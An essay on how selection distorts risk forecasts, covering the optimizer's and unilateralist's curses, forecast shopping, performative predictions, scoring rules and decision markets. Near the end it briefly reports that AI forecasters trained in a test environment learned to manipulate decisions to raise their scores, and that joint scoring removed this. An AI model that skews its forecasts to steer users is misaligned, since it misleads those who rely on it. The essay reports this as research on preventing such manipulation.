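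Selection does harm under any of three conditions. The first is that the forecasts are unbiased but not calibrated, because nobody has adjusted them towards the base rate, the overall frequency of disaster among such projects. The second is that the user chooses using information or motives that are correlated with the forecaster's error. The third is that the user collects several forecasts and picks the most favourable.

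### The optimizer's curse

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many separate assessments of the same project, whatever that project's true risk. Unbiased estimates are often not calibrated, because the projects with unusually low estimates include many that the forecaster has underestimated by chance.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a user who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the best-looking option should expect disappointment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a very short proof, which works for risks as follows. Let *r* be a project's true risk and *e* its estimated risk. Let *c* be the project the user chooses because it has the lowest estimate, and *b* the project that is really the safest. Then

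*e*<sub>*c*</sub> − *r*<sub>*c*</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>*b*</sub> − *r*<sub>*c*</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>*b*</sub> − *r*<sub>*b*</sub>.

The first step holds because *c* has the lowest estimate, and the second because *b* has the lowest true risk. The estimates are unbiased, so the average of *e*<sub>*b*</sub> − *r*<sub>*b*</sub> is zero, and the average of *e*<sub>*c*</sub> − *r*<sub>*c*</sub> can't be above zero. If there is any chance of choosing the wrong project, the average for *c* is below zero, so the chosen project is riskier on average than its estimate.

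The effect can be large. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces examples from Smith and Winkler that assume independent, normally distributed errors. If three options are equally good, the one that looks best turns out worse than forecast by, on average, 85% of the standard deviation of the errors, which is a measure of their typical size. With ten options, the average shortfall is 154%. So if ten designs all carry a 10% risk and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the design that looks safest will, on average, appear to carry a risk of about 7%.

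When the options' true values differ, the user picks the best one more often and the expected disappointment shrinks, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the user picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

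The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the base rate before choosing. Suppose the true risks of a company's projects average 10% and have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points too. If both follow normal distributions, the best guess for a project is

base rate + *w* × (estimate − base rate), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true risks and σ that of the errors. In this case *w* is one half, so the company should treat an estimate of 6% as 8%. If the errors were twice as large, *w* would be one fifth, and the company should treat the same estimate as 9.2%. A company with a threshold of 7% that took the estimate at face value would wrongly go ahead in both cases.

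Shrinking also removes the disappointment. If the company picks the project with the lowest of ten such estimates, that estimate will average about 5.6% before shrinking and 7.8% after, and the project's true risk will also average about 7.8%. The two match because the shrunk estimate is the average true risk given all the estimates. The company chooses using only those estimates, so knowing which project it chose adds no information about the risk. Shrinking has turned unbiased estimates into calibrated forecasts, which still match the true risk on average after this kind of selection.

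Allowing for noise in the estimates can also change which option looks best. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box was labelled 50, and its label was exact. The other nine had very noisy labels, the highest of which was 60, but each held 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise would choose the box labelled 50 over the one labelled 60.

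Other readers objected that the correction needs a base rate, which is itself an estimate and may only hide old mistakes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* concedes much of this. The guarantee fails if the user's assumptions about the true values are wrong, and people who know little tend to assume too wide a spread, so they shrink their estimates too little. Smith and Winkler partly address the objection by estimating the base rate in part from the options being compared. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a shrinkage method beat existing corrections in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta has many cases to learn from, whereas for an untried technology the base rate may be the main thing people disagree about.

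Another remedy, which needs no base rate, is to choose a project using one set of estimates and then judge it by a second, independent estimate. The choice doesn't bias the second estimate, because that estimate played no part in it. But the user has to accept the second estimate. A user who goes ahead when it is low and orders a third when it is high is again selecting among estimates.

### When the choice is related to the error

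A company may know something that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 projects a 4% risk. The companies' private tests have found a fault in 20 of them, and these carry a 12% risk, while the other 80 carry 2%. The forecasts are calibrated because the average risk across all 100 projects is 4%.

The effect of selection depends on how the companies use their tests. If they cancel the 20 faulty projects, the risk among those that go ahead is 2%, half the forecast. But a company with a clean test can show a regulator better evidence than the forecast, so the forecasts that reach the regulator may come mainly from companies that want to withhold their test results. If only the companies with the 20 faulty projects submit the forecast, the regulator sees a forecast of 4% for projects whose risk is 12%.

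Insurers call this problem adverse selection. If a disaster costs 1,000, the fair premium at a 4% risk is 40. When cover is voluntary, companies that have found a fault will pay 40 to insure against an expected loss of 120, but the others would be paying twice what their cover is worth. An insurer that ends up with only the faulty projects loses an average of 80 on each policy. If all 100 projects go ahead and must carry insurance, the premiums match the expected claims.

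A user's motive does not make forecasts less accurate if it is unrelated to their error. Suppose a director goes ahead with every project forecast below 5% because her bonus depends on the number of launches. This does not make those forecasts worse unless she also rushes the work in a way the forecaster can't see. Own-action forecasts often have a more direct connection between motive and error, because the company supplies much of the forecaster's evidence. If its staff write more flattering documents about the projects they want most, the forecasts for those projects will be too low. An honest forecaster could then have a record that looks good only because it includes projects nobody cared about.

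### Asking several tools

Forecast shopping means obtaining several forecasts and using the most favourable one. A simple model shows how much damage this does. In the model, half of all projects carry a 1% risk of disaster and half carry 10%, so the base rate is 5.5%. A tool labels each project "low" or "high" and is right 80% of the time.

Out of 1,000 projects, the tool gives a low label to 400 of the 500 safer ones and 100 of the 500 dangerous ones. The 500 projects with low labels lead to 14 disasters on average, 4 from the safer projects and 10 from the dangerous ones, which is a rate of 2.8%. A user who takes a low label to mean a 2.8% risk therefore has a calibrated forecast, and isn't misled if they go ahead based on the label alone.

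Now the company uses three tools with independent errors and goes ahead if any of them gives a low label. A safer project is stopped only if all three tools are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.8%, so 496 of the 500 go ahead. A dangerous project is stopped only if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 51.2%, so 244 go ahead. The company should expect 4.96 + 24.4 = 29.4 disasters in 740 projects, or 4.0%.

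With ten tools, practically all the safer projects pass, and so do 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the dangerous ones. The risk is then 5.2%, close to the base rate. The general formula for *k* tools is

risk = [0.01(1 − 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>) + 0.10(1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>)] / [(1 − 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>) + (1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>)].

| Rule for going ahead | Projects out of 1,000 | Risk per project | Expected disasters |
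|---|---|---|---|
| The only tool says low | 500 | 2.8% | 14 |
| Any of three tools says low | 740 | 4.0% | 29 |
| Any of ten tools says low | 946 | 5.2% | 50 |
| At least two of three tools say low | 500 | 1.9% | 10 |
| No tools, everything goes ahead | 1,000 | 5.5% | 55 |

The risk per project understates the harm, because shopping among tools also gets more projects approved. With ten tools, the risk per project nearly doubles, but the number of disasters is about three and a half times as high.

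Extra tools don't in themselves raise the risk, though. If the company goes ahead only when at least two of the three labels are low, it undertakes as many projects as with one tool and has fewer disasters. Depending on the rule it applies to the same three labels, the company cuts its risk to 1.9% or raises it to 4.0%.

A shopper who stops at the first low label is harder to catch, since she has only one low label to show and may have asked only two or three tools. If she got it on the first attempt, the risk is 2.8%. If she got it on the second, the high and low labels cancel out and the risk is back to 5.5%. If she got it on the third, the risk is 8.2%, the same as for a project that a single tool has labelled high. A board that sees only the low label can't tell these cases apart, but it could work out the right figure if it also knew how many tools she had asked.

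People can shop for a favourable label without meaning to, because checking bad news seems responsible. Suppose a company accepts every low label but sends each high label back for a second, independent assessment, and goes ahead if that one is low. A project then passes if either assessment is low, which raises the risk from 2.8% to 3.5%. The same happens if managers accept low labels but override high ones whenever their own judgement, equally good and independent, is favourable. Checking low labels as carefully as high ones would avoid this bias.

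Choosing a tool by its past score creates a related problem. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses a set of models that are all equally good on average. The highest total score among them still tends to exceed that average, simply because it is the highest of several. A buyer who chooses the top scorer of ten tools should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse in future.

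All these figures assume that the tools' errors are independent. If every tool runs on the same language model and reads the same websites, they may make the same mistakes. Shared errors reduce both the risk added by shopping for a low label and the protection an honest user gets from a second opinion. If ten tools always give the same label, the risk stays at 2.8% whether the user shops among them or takes a majority vote. If the tools share one label for half of the projects and err independently on the rest, asking ten and accepting any low label gives a risk of 4.4%, while a majority vote of three gives 2.4%.

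### Many users with one forecast each

The same effect can occur when each user consults only one tool and follows its forecast. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each asks a different tool and publishes only if the label is low. The recipe becomes public if any of the ten labels is low, so the calculation for ten tools applies unchanged.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem in general. They imagine *N* actors, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each acts if the action seems beneficial. Let its true value be *V*, and let each actor's estimate be *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, one actor rejects a harmful action with probability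 *F*(−*V*), and all of them reject it with probability *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The probability that somebody goes ahead is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful, with *V* = −1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere. If each had the same 16% chance of going ahead, at least one would do so 97% of the time.

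Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when people are unselfish and not optimistic in general, because the most optimistic of many unbiased estimates is usually too optimistic. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released them. The curse also works in reverse: when any one actor can block something, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. This can happen in the United Nations Security Council, where five countries each hold a veto.

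Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which an actor who could act or block alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts or blocks too often. They suggest several ways to follow it, such as sharing evidence and reasoning. If the actors can't share these, each can estimate the value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic, much as a careful bidder at an auction assumes that if she wins, she valued the item more than anyone else did. In one version of the model, where the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four actors, only if it exceeds 1.

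The actors can instead leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote, even when they disagree with the result. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which led to research guidelines. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as an actor who knows the true value.

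### Would sensible actors avoid the curse anyway?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that informal discussions of the curse leave out an important assumption, that the actors take their own impressions at face value. Suppose three scientists each form an impression of whether publishing a paper would do good, and each impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression notices that her choice matters only if neither of the others publishes. If they follow their impressions, both must then have unfavourable ones. With one impression in favour and two against, the chance that publishing would do good is 25%, so she doesn't publish.

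But if everyone reasons like this and always stays silent, silence reveals nothing about anyone's impression, so she should trust her own and publish. The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time when her impression is favourable, about 15% of the time if there are 15 scientists. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, had already proved the related result that when identical actors who can't communicate all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

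Randomizing helps, but only to a limited extent. If all 15 scientists act on their own impressions, somebody publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they randomize, that falls to about 43%, but they fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. Adding more scientists doesn't eliminate these errors. The same 15 would do better to confer, since a majority vote among them would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

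It also assumes that the scientists want the same thing, know roughly how many others there are and make independent errors. The post cites research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions, where they face the related winner's curse. But those firms paid for their own mistakes, whereas a company that would bear only a fiftieth of the harm from an accident has much less reason to be modest about its estimate.

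### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, accepts the model but disputes its importance. It points out that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The post says that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back. A general rule of conformity would add to these restraints. Where an action is dangerous, critics can argue about the specific harm instead.

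Bostrom and colleagues had already admitted that their principle might not have served humanity well in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and accept that most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include more people than Ellsberg's colleagues. They also think the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. It would still be a bias worth correcting where that deference has faded.

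The historical examples are less relevant to dangerous projects than they look. Tubman and the slaveholders did not make different estimates of a common good, so the model doesn't describe their disagreement. If Semmelweis had been wrong, his colleagues would have washed their hands unnecessarily. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, another hero in the post, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, so his example does little to support going ahead. History seems to support acting alone when a mistake would do little harm or be reversible, but it provides much less evidence about actions that could kill millions of people.

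Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, is roughly right about when the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. The curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where later stages may not catch the mistake. Armstrong's example is research that modifies flu viruses. Defenders of this research relied on the safety reviews used for ordinary scientific projects.

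### One tool for everyone

If the problem comes from many separate forecasts, everyone could use the same one. In the virus recipe example, this lowers the risk from 5.2% to 2.8%, because ten laboratories sharing one label have only one chance of getting it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule in which only the tallest actor may decide. This removes the group's bias towards action but leaves everyone exposed to that person's mistakes.

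*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes an extreme case in which the first hundred members of a large population form a "Senate" that pools its information, and everyone else follows its decision. The chance that the Senate is wrong does not depend on how many people follow it, so the followers add no information. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the same point: if 90% of a population takes its opinion from a guru, the large majority that results reflects only one person's judgement.

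Whether a shared mistake is worse depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose ten laboratories are each considering a different experiment on a new type of virus, and every experiment carries a 10% risk. If they use ten independent tools that are each wrong 20% of the time, two laboratories go ahead on average. If they share one tool that gives a single label to the whole type, there is a 20% chance that all ten go ahead and an 80% chance that none do, so the average is still two.

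The chance of at least one disaster is 18% with separate tools and 13% with the shared tool, because the shared tool's mistakes coincide. But the shared tool raises the chance of two or more disasters from 1.6% to 5.3%. The shared tool is therefore better if a single accident could kill everyone, and separate tools are better if society could recover from one accident but not from several at once.

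Copying what others do is a poor substitute for sharing evidence. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models actors who keep receiving private evidence but can see only each other's actions. If they start with a mistaken consensus, they keep conforming even as contrary evidence arrives, so none of them sees the others' evidence and the mistake can last a long time. With normally distributed evidence, any number of such actors will eventually make mistakes more often than four who share their evidence. Laboratories should therefore exchange their forecasts and the reasons for them, because seeing that nobody else has gone ahead isn't enough.

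The best arrangement in this model is to use several independent tools but make a single decision. If nine tools assess each project and all the laboratories follow the majority, the risk per project is 1.2%, less than half the risk with one shared tool. The comment about the guru ends with a slogan that fits this arrangement, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." But a laboratory that wants to go ahead will usually find at least one low label among the nine, and it can reword the question until it gets another. The majority vote works only if the laboratories agree on the question, the tools and the voting rule before any of them sees a label.

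## Theory: scoring and honesty when the forecast changes the choice

Laboratories that want to combine nine tools by vote must first check the tools' past forecasts to decide which nine are good enough. River forecasts are easy to check, because the river rises or stays low whatever a shopkeeper does. Checking is much harder when people's responses to a forecast can hide or change the outcome. Forecasts of catastrophes are harder still to check, because a forecaster may never see one in a whole career.

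### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose every company in an industry cancels any project with a forecast risk above 5%. After ten years, the forecaster has many outcomes to check his low forecasts against, but none for his high ones. If he gives 20% to a type of project that really carries a 1% risk, nobody finds out, because every such project is cancelled. If he instead gives 1% to a type that really carries a 20% risk, the projects go ahead and the accidents soon show that he was wrong.

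Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. The record contains outcomes only for cases that a decision let through, and courts likewise lack outcomes for defendants they keep in jail. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, therefore distinguish two ways of being correct. Forecasts are observationally correct if they are right about the outcomes of actions people may take after seeing them, and counterfactually correct if they are right about the outcomes of actions people won't take. A record can test only observational correctness.

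Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also mislead when users know more than the forecaster. If companies cancel the projects in which their private tests have found faults, the projects that go ahead will have fewer accidents than the forecaster predicted. But if the forecaster lowers later forecasts to match, they will understate the risk for a company that hasn't tested its project.

One way to learn how rejected cases would have turned out is to go ahead with a few of them, chosen at random. A bank can afford the losses on a few small loans, but this method is too risky for laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

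### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of rising Covid cases is self-defeating if it leads a government to impose social distancing that stops the rise. Boeken and colleagues give a simple version in which the government imposes distancing only if the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. No probability can be right, because the wave never comes after a forecast above 50% and always comes after any other forecast.

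The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a probability for each action, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides. This works only if the forecast affects the number of cases solely through the government's decision. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the 100% forecast may be wrong.

Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem, because several different forecasts can be right. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate if the newspaper published it. The newspaper could therefore be perfectly calibrated even if it always chose the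 most harmful of the three.

A medical model can also look accurate while its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival, then treats only the patients with good forecasts. The model rightly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

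In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy. Without it, the figures are 70% and 30%. The model, built when everyone had treatment, forecasts 70% and 50%, and the clinic now treats only patients whose forecast is above 60%. Patients with fast tumours therefore go untreated, and 20 more in every 100 of them die within six months. Yet the model now separates the two groups better, because the gap in survival has grown from 20 points to 40. If the clinic monitors only this separation, known as discrimination, it will conclude that the model is a success.

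A calibration check would flag the model, because only 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast of survival now survive. But it would also flag a model whose forecasts helped save lives. If doctors treat everyone with a 20% forecast of a heart attack, and only 10% then have one, the model looks miscalibrated because the treatment worked.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider clinics that used to treat everybody or nobody and now treat only some patients, based on a forecast. They prove that if the forecasts are calibrated both before and after this change, the clinic has changed treatment only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In that case, using the forecasts has not improved the outcome they predict.

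A calibrated flood forecast can still be useful. Moving the stock doesn't affect the river, so the forecast stays calibrated, and the shopkeeper benefits because she wants to save her stock. The result applies to single forecasts of an outcome that the user's decision affects. A forecaster who gives a separate probability for each treatment can be both calibrated and useful.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by randomly giving some doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This measures the effect of using the forecasts, whereas the American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed mostly concerned model accuracy.

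### Disasters that have not happened yet

Even if actions neither hide nor change the outcomes, a low risk takes a long time to confirm. Suppose each run of an activity carries the same independent risk *p* of disaster. The chance of *n* runs without a disaster is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a risk of 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a disaster is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. It therefore takes about 300 runs without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

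A company that launches ten rockets a year would need 30 years without an accident to show that the risk of one is below 1% per launch, and 300 years to show that it is below 0.1%. By then it would be launching different rockets. A single accident would raise the number of launches needed to show a risk below 1% from 300 to about 470.

No such record is possible for human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause it. Insurers can justify a probability by counting past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining counts of small impacts with physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, and so have to rely on judgement.

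Those judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. But they believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a guess can't provide one.

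They also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the high end of their range.

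These numbers are so large partly because only 1% of the imagined questions are about rare events. A test of only rare events would reveal the exaggeration much sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of them will happen. If his forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. So overestimates of small risks are easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their point about comparable cases is harder to answer, because someone who is good at forecasting rare floods may be bad at forecasting AI.

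Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The two want policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

Governments can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability, either. If a precaution costs 1 and the disaster would cost 10,000, rejecting the precaution makes sense only if it would lower the probability of disaster by less than 0.01 percentage points. A government that rejects it has in effect estimated that the reduction is that small, and writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it.

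Another reader asked what such an estimate assumes about policy. The chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect any asteroid that threatened to. If they were certain to succeed, the chance would be about zero, but that would be a bad reason to stop the preparations that the estimate assumes.

### The risk among people who went ahead

A company deciding whether to release a product can make the same mistake. FutureSearch warned in its guide that delayed products might have more accidents even if every delay prevented some. For example, suppose 50 products are sound and 50 are faulty, and delaying a release halves the accident risk in both groups. The companies can partly tell which products are faulty, so they delay most of those and release most of the others immediately.

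| | Released at once | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products | 45 products, 2% risk each | 5 products, 1% risk each |
| Faulty products | 5 products, 20% risk each | 45 products, 10% risk each |
| Average risk, given what the companies chose | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Average risk if all 100 products were treated this way | 11% | 5.5% |

The conditional forecasts, 3.8% for immediate release and 9.1% for delay, are perfectly calibrated, but they make delay look more than twice as dangerous. The causal forecasts, 11% for immediate release and 5.5% for delay, show that delay halves the risk. Statisticians write the conditional risk of release as P(accident | release) and the causal risk as P(accident | do(release)), where "do" means someone imposes the release regardless of what they know about the product.

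The conditional forecast is often dangerously reassuring to users who want to go ahead. Sensible people mostly went ahead when their projects looked safe, so their accident rate is low. A company that releases a faulty product at once because of the 3.8% forecast is taking a 20% risk.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines Democrats asking for their chance of winning the presidency if they nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and if they nominate Gavin Newsom. A forecaster might reason that the party would choose a socialist only during an economic crisis that voters would blame on the Republicans. The forecaster could therefore give Ocasio-Cortez 90% and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would have the better chance in any given situation. Alexander's solution is to ask an AI tool directly for the causal forecast, although nobody can grade the answer afterwards.

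### When only the chosen action earns a score

All these difficulties arise even if the forecaster is honest. The usual way to encourage honesty is to pay her by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the highest average score when she reports what she believes. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared error. If she reports *f* and the true chance is *p*, her average score is

1 − (*f* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

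Reporting *p* reduces the squared term to zero. The last term depends on how unpredictable the event is and is largest when *p* is 50%. A weather forecaster can't change it, but a forecaster whose client acts on her forecasts can reduce it by steering the client towards a choice with a more predictable outcome.

Suppose a funder will support whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The forecaster knows that project A would succeed 50% of the time and B 10% of the time. If she reports these chances honestly, the funder chooses A, and her average score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If she reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the funder chooses B, and her average score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Nobody runs A, so nobody discovers the lie, and the funder supports a project that is 40 percentage points less likely to succeed.

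The example adapts one by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Othman and Sandholm also proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this when the user always takes the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result. In their example, a traffic forecaster who finds one road hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there, so that the drivers all take the other road, where he is usually right.

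### Decision markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have separate contracts on the results of each possible action, and the organiser uses the prices to choose among the actions. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that the contracts for rejected actions become void, so someone who pushes down the price of a good option until the organiser rejects it loses nothing on those trades.

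The standard remedy is to give every action some chance of selection. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that the organiser must also divide each payment by the chance of the action chosen. Suppose the funder takes the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. An honest forecaster then receives an average of

0.95 × (0.75 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.91 / 0.05) = 1.66.

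The chances cancel out, so she gains nothing by steering the funder towards B. If she reports 5% for A, her average score on A falls to about 0.55 and her total payment to about 1.46.

To get honest forecasts, the funder has to support the worse project one time in 20, which lowers the average chance of success by 2 percentage points. Honest forecasts may be worth that loss. But suppose the worse option is an experiment with a 30% chance of starting a pandemic. The laboratory would have to commit to running the experiment if it were selected at random. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to choosing sufficiently bad actions at random, and a laboratory certainly shouldn't commit to running this one.

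Reducing the chance of the worse option to one in a million doesn't solve the problem, because a $1 payment then becomes $1 million whenever that option comes up. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a method that needs no randomizing. Suppose a company choosing between two products has private test results for one of them. It asks experts to forecast those results, pays them for accuracy, and uses their forecasts to choose the better product. The experts' pay doesn't depend on the choice, so they can't profit by manipulating it. In simulations where each private signal was right two-thirds of the time, software agents learned to choose about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information.

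The test has to be a good guide to the real outcome, and the experts must not know its result or collude. A company that has no suitable information can give one expert a share of its profits in return for his information, and then ask the others to forecast it. For a dangerous technology, the information could be the result of an unpublished safety test. But the experts would then be forecasting that result, so their forecasts would leave out any danger the test can't detect.

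Hudson's own solution is to pay two forecasters according to the difference between their scores. If both report 5% for A, either could gain by honestly reporting 50% instead. If the funder uses the more favourable forecast for each project, she will then choose A, and the honest forecaster will score 0.75 on average while the other scores 0.55. Steering the funder towards B no longer helps either forecaster, because a more predictable project raises both scores equally. Hudson's proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and its basic form rules out lasting lies only about the best option. In a simple test environment, training AI forecasters this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned. However, if two forecasters share a mistake, neither gains by correcting the other.

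The user could also pay the forecaster a share of the results. This would remove her reason to steer him away from his best option, but it would also give her the same interests as him. If an accident would mostly harm other people, she would have as little reason to worry about it as he does.

### When publishing the forecast is enough

A forecaster may gain from dishonesty even when nobody is choosing between options. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% plus half of whatever probability a newspaper publishes. An honest newspaper publishes 40%, which makes the chance 40%, and scores 0.76 on average. If it publishes 0% instead, the chance falls to 20%, which helps the bank, and the newspaper's average score rises to 0.80. But if the chance is 30% plus half of the published figure, the honest forecast is 60%, and the newspaper scores best by publishing 100%, which raises the chance of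 a run to 80%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the forecast with the best average score almost never matches what the forecaster believes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They found scoring rules that make the error as small as the user likes if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. They show that their approach can't do this with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

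Boeken and colleagues suggest leaving unpredictability out of the score. If the user takes the same action *n* times and the event happens in a proportion *p̂* of them, the forecaster's penalty is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction allows for chance variation in *p̂*. In the first version of the bank example, the expected penalty is zero for an honest newspaper and 0.04 for one that publishes 0%. But the forecaster who lies about project A also has an expected penalty of zero, since the funder never runs it, so she now does equally well whether she lies or is honest. The formula also needs at least two comparable cases for each action, so it can't score a one-time decision.

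### Forecasters who want a particular decision

Forecasters may also care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the kickback is $100 and the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 39%. If he reports 41%, she rents the hall, and his expected squared error rises by only 0.0004. Accuracy pay would have to exceed $250,000 per unit of squared error to make this lie unprofitable. Paying him $100 whenever his forecast leads her to choose the park would be much cheaper. He would then have no reason to prefer the hall, and even a small bonus for accuracy would give him a reason to report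 what he believes.

Boutilier works out which payments of this kind make honesty the forecaster's best strategy. To set them, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. If she knows this only roughly, she can limit the lying but can't rule it out. In high-stakes decisions, the payments may also be impractical. A contractor who would earn $10 million from a launch would have to be paid about $10 million to give a forecast that stopped it, so the launch director would do better to ask someone with no stake in the decision.

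Bonuses for accuracy are an especially weak deterrent to lying when the disaster is rare. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% increases her expected squared error by 0.000081. If her bonus falls by $10,000 for each point of squared error, the lie costs her 81 cents on average. With the logarithmic score at the same rate, it costs her about $141 on average, which is a stronger deterrent but still trivial next to the value of most contracts.

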